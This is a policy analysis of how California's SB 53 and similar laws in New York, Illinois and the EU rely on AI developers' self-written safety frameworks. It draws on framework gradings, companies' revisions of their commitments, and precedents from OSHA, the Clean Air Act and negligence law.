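The laws in California and New York make large developers follow frameworks they write themselves, so the public gets only as much protection as the developers promise. Researchers who graded twelve frameworks in 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, gave them low marks. The leading companies have also weakened important promises, both before and after the law applied.

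### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% on one it fully met. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase like "may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the groups and another for the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency.

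Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best commitment any company had made on each of the 65 criteria would score 54%, so legislators could have written a standard that scored three times the median using only existing commitments. But a commitment is weak evidence of feasibility if no company has had to keep it. Companies outside the five leading developers had the best score on 16 of the criteria, and they may find ambitious commitments easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

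Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for looking for kinds of risk that haven't been identified yet, and the other three scored at most 10%. None reached 25% for stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it accepts. The median score for precautions against losing control of a model was 6%, because companies tended to describe research plans instead of safeguards. The companies did better on procedure. Ten had fairly clear rules for deciding whether to develop or release a model, although senior executives usually kept the final say. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

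These scores compare a young industry with aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. They also cover only what companies put in writing. A company may do more than it promises, or it may promise a danger threshold and then set it too high to matter.

The graders had some stake in the results. Their organization, SaferAI, helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. One co-author, Siméon Campos, criticized RSPs in 2023, and the criteria come from a risk management scheme on which he was lead author. The low scores are therefore not independent support for his criticism. But the graders published their reasons for all 780 scores, so others can check them.

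### Did companies keep their earlier promises?

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The companies scored 53% on average.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but that doesn't match the individual scores it reports.) Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero doesn't prove that a company's security was poor, since companies have good reasons to keep such details secret, and several of the eleven mostly don't develop models. The scoring was generous on other questions. For example, Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations,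 although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Companies seem to keep promises most reliably when doing so helps sales, so a legal duty probably adds least for capability reports and most for information they find awkward to disclose.

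Some companies broke the Seoul commitments more plainly. Stelling and colleagues list six signatories that never published a framework, including the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Elon Musk's xAI published one that promised to share test results, but the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. SB 53 would now require a large developer to publish a report by the day of release.

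The newest grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies from A to F on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. The table shows the companies that appear in at least two of the three studies.

| Company | White House commitments kept, by public evidence (2024) | Quality of framework (2025) | Index grade for framework (2026) | Index grade overall (2026) |
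|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded | not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not graded | not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | not graded | not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | not graded | not graded |
| xAI | not graded | 16% | D | F |

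Among the other signatories of the White House commitments, IBM scored highest at 53% and Apple lowest at 13%. Salesforce scored 50%, and Adobe, Palantir, Inflection, Stability AI and Scale AI each scored 37%. Two small developers, Magic and Naver, scored 11% and 10% respectively for their frameworks. In the index, Z.ai and Alibaba got D- overall, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The index is the least neutral of the three. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which sponsored SB 53. Mistral complained that the method penalizes open models. But all three studies rank Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two, so the campaigners who took Anthropic as their model chose one of the better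 examples available.

### How companies have revised their promises

Anthropic began cutting back its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) long before any law referred to such documents. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists every revision. In October 2024 the company stopped specifying its tests in advance and extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to have tests ready for the next safety level by the time its models reached the current one. In May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3 protections, it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee stealing model weights, from the threats that its ASL-3 security had to withstand.

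The largest change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Anthropic gave several reasons:

- Tests had not settled whether models had crossed its thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which was too much to call the risk low but too little to prove it high.
- Governments had acted slowly, and American politics had turned toward competitiveness.
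- A single company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. The think tank RAND had called the strongest standard for protecting weights "currently not possible".
- If a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

Anthropic also wrote that it could have kept the promise and defined the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. Withdrawing the promise openly was more honest and let critics see what had changed.

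Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. In the current wording, if Anthropic clearly leads the field, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. If every competitor with such a model has strong precautions, Anthropic will match them, and will delay if it must. Neither commitment covers the situation that looks most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case. If it justifies going ahead largely by the risks that others already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision.

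Anthropic's RSP already had a limited form of this exception before 2026. The version that Stelling and colleagues graded said the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones made Anthropic's own contribution to the risk small. The February 2026 revision turned that limited exception into the general rule.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Anthropic answers that it always meant the Responsible Scaling Policy to be a living document. That is a fair defense against the charge of a formal breach, but the promise was valuable mainly because it was supposed to hold even when it became hard to keep. At the end of November, the company did pause the general release of new advanced models. A company can therefore withdraw a promise without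 abandoning the practice, although nobody outside Anthropic could have made it pause.

Google DeepMind changed its framework in September 2025 with much less explanation. Version 2.0 set a threshold for models that could substantially accelerate AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". It also replaces the names of three internal councils with an "appropriate governance function", and lets the company weigh the risk it adds against the risk competitors' models already pose. The revision extended the framework to manipulation and misaligned models, so it covers more dangers but is less specific about when the company would act. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker wording.

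xAI's changes were cruder. Between February and August 2025 it changed "would" to "may" in several places, and a promise to notify law enforcement immediately became "we may notify". It dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Its draft had also contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version left out. By then Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

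In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause about rivals to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions are better than nothing, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

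Such clauses are dangerous when several companies have them. If one company lowers its safeguards, a second may cite the first to justify lowering its own, and a third may then cite both. The Frontier Model Forum has replied on its members' behalf that a company with fixed thresholds loses ground to competitors with weaker safeguards. That is a real problem, and a good reason for the law to set the same threshold for every company.

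*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), claims that each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around" its commitments over two years. ARI doesn't list the episodes, and it uses the claim to argue for standards set by government. The claim is still broadly right. Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly walked commitments back. The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI, like Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, weakened or abandoned a pledge to pause at a danger threshold. The charge that OpenAI worked around a commitment is probably based on an allegation about one of its coding models.

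### An alleged breach and a disputed threshold

The best-known allegation that a company broke SB 53 is the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which depends on ambiguous wording in OpenAI's framework. According to Fortune, OpenAI said it had tried to clarify that wording in the safety report it released with the model. OpenAI may well have always meant its narrower reading. But a promise restrains a company very little if the company can resolve an ambiguity in its own favor on the day it releases a model. A court might prefer the framework's plain wording, but the state's November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns other conduct, so it probably won't settle which reading applies.

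A second dispute concerned Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. Under the RSP, Anthropic crosses a threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and the automation of research plausibly explains much of the increase. This test is demanding because, for example, if yearly progress had been equivalent to using nine times as much computing power, it would have to become equivalent to using 81 times as much.

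Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research less than twice as fast. METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was a speed-up of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that calling the figure roughly two would have told readers more.

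METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by July. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, concluded from the published findings that Anthropic had already crossed the RSP's threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than what it had observed in current models.

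Anthropic's wording probably didn't violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, since 1.97 is below two and METR accepted the main conclusion. The difference mattered more under the company's own rules. Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, and its commitments about competitors may apply. Anthropic had rewritten the threshold twice since February, most recently on July 8, a week before the date of the models that METR reviewed. It explained both changes and admitted that the threshold had been hard to define, but outsiders can't easily hold a company to a threshold it is still revising.

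Anthropic gave METR access before conceding that it had met the threshold, which counts in Anthropic's favor. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's assessment on trust.

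In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier that it had not noticed earlier, according to rud.is' commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). As a result, it revised its past assessment of the risk that models would help people make known chemical and biological weapons. If Anthropic's binding compliance framework promises continuous screening, the gap could count as a violation even though it was accidental. A lawyer might reasonably question whether the company should have promised anything so definite.

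### Why a binding promise may become a vaguer one

Suppose a lab's safety team wants outside testers to spend four weeks with every new model. The lab could promise that in its framework, or promise to "seek outside testing where appropriate." It intends to do the same testing either way. If it releases five models a year, and each time there is a 10% chance that something goes wrong, such as the testers running out of time, it would break the precise promise about once every two years.

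Suppose also that the precise promise earns the lab $5 million a year from customers who trust it more. The vague promise earns nothing, but nobody can prove that the lab has broken it. With these invented figures, the lab's choice depends on what a broken promise costs:

| Consequences of a broken promise | Cost each time | Yearly value of the precise promise | Yearly value of the vague promise |
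|---|---|---|---|
| Bad publicity | $2 million | $5 million − $1 million = $4 million | $0 |
| Bad publicity and a $1 million fine | $3 million | $5 million − $1.5 million = $3.5 million | $0 |
| Bad publicity, the fine and $18 million in lawsuit costs | $21 million | $5 million − $10.5 million = −$5.5 million | $0 |

SB 53's maximum fine barely changes the calculation. The lab switches to the vague promise only when breaking the specific one would cost it more than $10 million, which would take a long lawsuit or serious damage to its reputation. Small fines at least give companies little reason to weaken their promises, though they also give little reason to keep them. If legislators raised the fines and still let companies choose the wording, they would probably get better compliance with weaker frameworks. They could avoid this by writing the four weeks of testing into the law, so that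 the lab couldn't choose a vague promise instead.

Economists call a related problem the ratchet effect, and their classic example is Soviet planning. A factory that can build 120 tractors a year might have a target of 100. Its manager gets a bonus for beating the target, but if the factory builds 120, the planners will make that next year's target. The manager therefore builds 102, which earns the bonus and hides what the factory can do. A company whose regulator sets its prices can have a similar reason to hide how far it could cut its costs.

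In AI, legislators would be in the planners' position. If they required every safety practice that a leading lab adopted, labs would have a reason to hold back new practices or keep quiet about them. But an AI law would also bind the lab's competitors, whereas the Soviet planners raised the target only for the factory that had shown what it could do. A lab that wants stricter rules for everyone, or expects to meet them more cheaply than its rivals, may therefore adopt a practice early to show that it works.

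The ratchet effect should therefore be weakest for a company like Anthropic and stronger for one that would rather have no new rules. In November 2026, Amodei did the opposite of what the effect predicts when he proposed new legal duties and said Anthropic had begun following them voluntarily. SB 53 also does not raise its requirements automatically, so a lab that adopts a new practice need only worry that a future bill will require it.

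### What companies published after the law took effect

Evidence since January 2026 gives some support to the argument about lawyers. Anthropic has both a binding compliance framework and a voluntary RSP, and Stelling and colleagues graded the RSP because they considered it more comprehensive. A company indifferent to legal risk might have put its best promises in the binding document. But Anthropic may have written the compliance framework to cover only what regulators ask about.

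The Future of Life Institute found that five leading developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. One would expect roughly this from laws that list the subjects a framework must cover but let the company choose its commitments. It isn't clear that the laws weakened the commitments, because many were already weak in 2025.

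Timing is the main reason to doubt that the law led companies to weaken their commitments. Anthropic made its first revisions in 2024, and xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their frameworks before SB 53 was signed. They might have anticipated it, since the bill was well advanced by August 2025 and Europe already had its Code of Practice. But Anthropic's biggest retreat was in the RSP, the document that California can't directly enforce, and it cited competition and politics, not liability, as its reasons.

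Competition could explain most of this even if lawyers played no part. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that rivals can undercut a lab by spending less on safety, so when one lab lowers its standards, others face market pressure to follow. Rost judged that the labs' voluntary commitments fail four of six tests of good governance, such as whether outsiders can hold the company to account. These are one person's judgments, but the argument fits the reasons Anthropic gave in February.

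Some companies have also published far more than they had to. Anthropic's August risk report ran to 186 pages. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) admitted that he had been wrong to doubt the value of these reports, because the company was revealing alarming things it could have kept to itself. Anthropic also let METR review part of its February report, although the RSP did not yet require an outside review. A company that put legal caution first would be unlikely to have made these disclosures or allowed the review. METR (2026) published its criticisms in May, then updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

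This points to the best objection to the argument about lawyers, which is that strict promises can benefit a company. Customers, recruits and regulators may prefer a company that commits itself clearly, and bad grades embarrass companies. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessment, particularly when it affects hiring or relations with regulators. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the index after publishing a more detailed framework. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that its survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and that more than half the companies answered it this time, compared with almost none at first. He has an obvious interest in claiming that the survey has influence, but the response rate did rise.

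Publicity seems to reward disclosure more than firm commitments, though. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause and still kept first place in the index, with the same overall grade as the previous winter. Its third-quarter revenue shows no sign that many customers left because of the change. Publicity also has little effect on companies that don't mind a bad grade. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the only companies to fail, did not answer the institute's survey, and neither did Alibaba.

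## What happened when other industries' own practices became law?

American legislators and judges have long based legal duties on industries' existing practices, with very different results. Most federal limits on chemicals in workplace air still date from about 1968. Federal limits on toxic air pollution start from what the cleanest plants achieve, and regulators have tightened some of them a lot. In negligence cases, a judge can decide that a whole industry has been careless.

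### Workplace chemicals

Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970. Section 6(a) of the act, reproduced in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, gave the government two years to adopt existing federal standards and "national consensus" standards as OSHA's first rules, without the usual notice, comments and hearings. It had to adopt each standard unless doing so would not make workers safer. If two standards conflicted, it had to choose the more protective one.

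In 1971 OSHA used the shortcut to issue about 425 limits on how much of a substance workplace air may contain. According to a later court opinion, *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations* (Justia), most were already rules for federal contractors, and those rules copied the 1968 recommendations of the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private association of specialists who work for government agencies and universities. OSHA was therefore borrowing expert advice rather than companies' existing practices, but its approach is still a close precedent for legislators who save time by borrowing a standard that someone else has written.

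The ACGIH revises its recommendations every year, but after the two years ran out, OSHA could adopt the revisions only through full rulemaking. It has to publish a proposal, take comments and hold a hearing if anyone asks for one. The act also requires OSHA to explain why its rule is better if it differs substantially from a national consensus standard, which makes it harder to move away from the borrowed text. After a 1980 Supreme Court decision about benzene, OSHA also had to show that workers' current exposure posed a significant risk. By 1988 it had issued only 24 standards for particular substances through full rulemaking.

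OSHA then tried to update the limits all at once. It said that reviewing the chemicals already in use one at a time would take decades. In January 1989 it issued a rule on 428 substances, which lowered 212 limits and set 164 new ones. About 90% of the limits in the rule were identical to the ACGIH's. OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent 55,000 illnesses and 683 deaths a year.

Industry groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, sued OSHA. The industry groups said OSHA had too little evidence for its limits, while the federation said the limits were too weak. For one chemical, vinyl bromide, OSHA expected 40 extra deaths per 1,000 exposed workers even under the new limit.

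In July 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the entire rule. The judges let OSHA combine many substances in one rule but required it to justify each limit separately. OSHA had to show that the old exposure was significantly dangerous, and that each affected industry could meet the new limit and afford the cost. It had mostly argued in general terms. To show that dry cleaners could afford a stricter limit on a solvent, for instance, it had compared their costs with the sales and profits of all "personal services", including barbers and funeral homes.

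This ruling shows that existing practice may not settle arguments about feasibility. OSHA wrote in the rule that it had based its feasibility analysis on what industry was already achieving or could achieve with off-the-shelf equipment. The judges were convinced that dry cleaners had the technology to meet the new limit of 25 parts per million for the dry cleaning solvent. The industry's own figures showed that shops with newer equipment averaged 23.2. But OSHA still had to prove that dry cleaners could afford the equipment, and for most substances it had not measured what particular industries could do. The judges also asked why every industry needed OSHA's four-year grace period if many companies already used the technology.

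The ruling removed even the limits that nobody had challenged. The AFL-CIO's Margaret Seminario told *Multinational Monitor* (1992) that the court's reasoning was "not incorrect" but the outcome was extreme. OSHA went back to enforcing the older limits in March 1993, according to NOAA's *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*.

OSHA now acknowledges that many of its limits are outdated and don't adequately protect workers. Since 1970 it has completed full standards with new limits for only 16 substances. It suggests that employers consider stricter limits from the ACGIH, a federal research institute or California, which enforces its own. Many large companies have adopted stricter internal guidelines, while the federal minimum has mostly stayed the same.

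The courts were only partly to blame. In 2007 testimony published by House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats, a witness said that legal obstacles "don't fully explain the near complete halt" in new standards, and pointed to a lack of political will at the Labor Department. The judges had told OSHA in 1992 that it could ask Congress for permission to update limits in bulk, but Congress never gave that permission.

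### Toxic air pollution

Before 1990, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had wide discretion over toxic air pollutants but set standards for only seven in two decades (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992, *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act*). The old law required it to protect public health with an "ample margin of safety", which is very hard to define for a chemical that may cause some cancer at any dose. In 1990, Congress told the agency to base its standards first on what plants were already achieving and to deal with the remaining danger later.

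Under the Clean Air Act, EPA sorts plants into categories. Within each category, the limit for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of those for which EPA has data, or by the best five if the category has fewer than 30 plants. New plants must at least match the best-controlled similar plant. These minimums apply regardless of cost, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. Envtl. Protection Agency* (2001). EPA (2015) says that it ranks plants partly from their answers to questionnaires, and that companies can generally choose their own equipment as long as they meet the limit.

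Suppose 50 plants make the same plastic, and on average they emit 20 grams of a toxic solvent per ton. The cleanest 12 percent are six plants. If those six emit 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 grams, their average is 4 grams, so EPA can't set the limit above 4. (The real calculation also allows for variation in each plant's emissions.) Only three of the 50 plants already comply, so even three of the cleanest six have to improve. A new plant can emit no more than 2 grams, the same as the cleanest existing plant.

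EPA next considers whether plants could do better than the minimum, this time taking cost into account. If it finds that they could reach 3 grams at a reasonable cost, it sets the limit at 3. The D.C. Circuit (2015) calls this going "beyond the floor".

This rule relies on existing practice and still forces nearly every plant to change, because it is based on the best plants rather than typical ones. But the limit depends on how EPA measures "best". According to an opinion on FindLaw, EPA once identified the technology used by the middle plant among the best performers that burn hazardous waste, then based the limit on the worst-performing plant with the same technology. In the example, if a badly run plant had the same filter as one of the cleanest and emitted 15 grams, this method would have produced a limit of 15 instead of 4. The court rejected the method in the *Cement Kiln* case.

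The act also requires EPA to review each standard at least every eight years and revise it "as necessary" in light of new practices and technology. EPA must separately check once, about eight years after setting a standard, whether the remaining pollution is still too dangerous, and tighten the standard if it is. Congress kept the old test of an ample margin of safety for this one-time check, so EPA no longer has to apply it before regulating.

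If a better filter let several of the 50 plants get down to 1 gram eight years later, EPA could lower the limit to, say, 1.5 grams, but it wouldn't have to repeat the 12% calculation. Environmental groups argued in court that EPA did have to repeat it, and lost, according to Justia's *Assoc. of Battery Recyclers v. EPA, et al* (2013). A plant that cuts its emissions therefore doesn't automatically tighten the limit for itself and everyone else, which weakens any incentive to hide what it can do. The drawback is that the limit changes only if EPA decides to change it.

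Regulators sometimes tighten a standard after a regular review. In 2012, EPA cut the emissions it allowed from lead smelters by 90%, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Association of Battery Recyclers, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013) describes. EPA relied on both the regular technology review and a check for remaining danger, so the cut wasn't due to the regular review alone. It also came 17 years after the original standard, although the law requires a review at least every eight years.

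An agency with the power to tighten rules can also loosen them. In 2024, the Biden administration adopted wide-ranging limits on pollution from petrochemical plants. Gardiner (2026) reports in *A hard-won rule to cut chemical plant pollution is being unraveled* that the Trump administration has since exempted scores of facilities and is working to rewrite the rule.

### The tugboats without radios

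Negligence law lets people sue for harm that someone caused by failing to take reasonable care. Companies often defend themselves by showing that they did what others in their industry do. In the best-known American case on this defense, two tugboats, the Montrose and the T.J. Hooper, were each towing three coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928. Each tug lost the last barge in its line in a gale off New Jersey.

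The government broadcast weather forecasts by radio twice a day. Four other tows had taken shelter at the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of the morning forecast, and the evening forecast was worse. The Montrose and the Hooper sailed past the breakwater because they had heard neither forecast. Their only radio receivers belonged to the captains and weren't working. The tugs' owner didn't supply receivers, and only one company on the coast did.

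On appeal, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs partly responsible for the losses. He agreed that common practice is usually reasonable, but he would not let an industry set its own test, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. A good radio receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug with a long string of barges had no other way to learn of some dangers.

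Hand also gave a narrower reason, which was that tugboat companies had no settled custom of going without radios, since some tugs had them and others didn't. When some people in a business have thought a device necessary, he wrote, a court can at least say that they were right and the others were "too slack". Supporters of SB 53 made a very similar argument, that one careful company's practice weakens other companies' excuses for not doing the same. A statute already required some ships to carry radio transmitters to call for help. Hand thought this had no bearing on whether the tugs needed receivers, so the existing legal minimum didn't limit what he could require.

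In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed reported court decisions about technologies other than AI. They found that following a standard almost never settles a case in the defendant's favor, and that breaking one is rarely enough to lose. They expect courts to use AI standards mainly as evidence of what was feasible and what developers knew. They also note that a company's departure from its own safety policy can count as evidence of negligence, which gives its lawyers another reason to keep the policy vague. The survey is preliminary because it covers a fairly small set of cases and they used ChatGPT for research and drafting.

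*Operational Agency* (2026) compares AI developers' safety logs and risk assessments to the tugs' radios, and argues that a developer that has them must act on them. A developer that ignores its own risk assessment has even less excuse than the tugboat captains, because it knew of the danger and they never heard the forecast. SB 53 could help injured people make this argument, because it requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

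Proving what reasonable care requires would be harder. According to a Lawfare article, courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence. But another warns that reasonable care works poorly as a standard when experts disagree about good practice, as they have for decades about how to write software. In 1928 nobody seriously doubted that a weather forecast was useful to a tug, but AI developers still disagree about basic questions, such as which test results should stop a release.

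### What allowed the standards to change

The three precedents differ in four ways that help explain why some standards moved and others didn't.

| | Workplace chemicals | Toxic air pollution | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures practice? | OSHA, industry by industry | EPA, from data on each plant | Witnesses for each side |
| Whose practice counts? | Mostly nobody's, since the limits came from expert advice | The best 12%, or the best five | Possibly a single careful company's |
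| Who can update the standard? | OSHA, with no deadline | EPA, which must review it every eight years | Any court that hears a case |
| Who bears the burden of change? | OSHA, for every substance | Plants, up to the minimum; EPA must justify going further | The injured person, who has to prove carelessness |

SB 53 gives no one the job of measuring and comparing what developers do. Outside researchers have graded developers' frameworks, so a state agency could presumably do something similar with better access.

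The law also holds each company to its own framework, not to the practices of the best or average developer. The researchers' 2025 grades show roughly what the Clean Air Act's approach would change. The five highest scores among the twelve companies were 34%, 33%, 24%, 21% and 20%, an average of about 26%, while the median was 18%. Only Anthropic and OpenAI would have met a minimum of 26%, and a new developer would have had to match Anthropic's 34%.

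Only California's legislature can update SB 53's requirements. OSHA's experience suggests that giving an agency the power to update them wouldn't be enough. EPA has a deadline as well as that power, and it can apply the 12% rule without first proving a significant risk.

Under California's SB 53, a company that wants a weaker framework only has to publish it with a justification, while anyone who wants stricter duties has to get a new bill past the companies and the governor. The law's protection can therefore get worse without a change in the law itself. This danger differs from the one at OSHA, where the 1968 limits could become outdated but employers couldn't rewrite them. SB 53 has no such fixed limits.

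### Where the comparison fails

The Clean Air Act's rule works best with many plants, but SB 53's full duties apply to perhaps five to eight companies. The top 12 percent of eight companies is about one company. Averaging the best five instead would include most or all of the industry, so the minimum would be close to the industry average. With so few companies, each could noticeably lower the minimum by weakening its own practices. They could also agree to hold back much more easily than 50 chemical plants could.

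Emissions can also be measured in units, unlike most of what a safety framework covers. A score of 26% combines judgments on 65 criteria, so a court couldn't sensibly fine a company for scoring 25% instead. Legislators could still apply the rule to practices that are easy to count, such as the number of days outside testers have with a model before its release. They would have to watch for companies that give testers many days but little useful access.

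Eight years between reviews is far too long for AI, where the first safety frameworks appeared only in 2023. An annual review might be frequent enough, but the agency would need staff who could keep up.

A more basic limitation of negligence law is that courts usually act only after someone has been hurt. Hand's ruling cost the tugs' owner part of the value of two barges and their coal, and the barges' crews survived. A developer that caused a catastrophe might not have enough money to compensate the victims, and its competitors would learn only afterward what reasonable care required.

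## Have other laws asked for more than labs already did?

Several have. The EU's code for AI developers and a 2026 law in Illinois both require more outside checking than SB 53 does, and two California bills introduced on December 7, 2026 would go much further. It is harder to tell whether SB 53 helped bring about the later measures, because legislators also had alarming new reasons to act in 2026.

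### Europe's code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. The European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on July 10, 2025, explains how a company can meet those duties. The code shows how far drafters can go beyond company frameworks when a statute already imposes the underlying duties. It can't show what follows from a modest first law, because it came out more than two months before Newsom signed SB 53.

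The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice is built around the safety framework, which labs already used, but it also requires things that companies were doing badly. Signatories have to search for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, for which nine of the twelve frameworks graded in 2025 scored zero. They also have to define measurable tiers of risk and justify the level they accept. CSIS concludes that no US state law covers as wide a range of models, risks and harms as the European rules, which cover, for example, large-scale manipulation of the public.

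The AI Act itself does not require third-party evaluations, as CSIS notes, but its code of practice asks signatories to have qualified outsiders test their models. A company can skip outside testing if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through that process, or if the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. The second exception is reasonable while good evaluators are scarce, but it also rewards a company that doesn't search very hard.

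The deadline for a first report on a serious incident depends on the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The break-in at Hugging Face, which California officials decided OpenAI did not have to report, looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI might still have argued that the code didn't apply to models it was only testing.

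Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Meta must still comply with the act and show in some other way that it does, whereas an American company that declined to join a voluntary pledge had no such obligation.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2, 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission has therefore had little time to show how strictly it will enforce them. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $68 billion, four times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum would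 be about $2 billion, some 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the laws in California and New York. Like those laws, the act covers large developers with revenue above $500 million, and its fines match New York's. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury.

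The main addition in the Illinois law is that each large developer must retain an independent third party to audit its compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. That is still two years before the audits that legislators cut from SB 53 would have started. The law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

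Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*, a summary of reporting by Ars Technica, describes the new duty differently, as annual reports on independent safety testing of models. A safety tester checks whether a model is dangerous, while a compliance auditor checks whether the company met its obligations, which under a law like this one largely means following a framework it wrote itself. An auditor could catch a lab that promised outside testing and then skipped it, whereas California might learn of this only from a whistleblower. But a company with a weak framework could still pass easily.

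The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with their financial auditors, and an auditor who wants next year's contract may be lenient. Publishing the results should help, since other experts can then criticize a careless audit.

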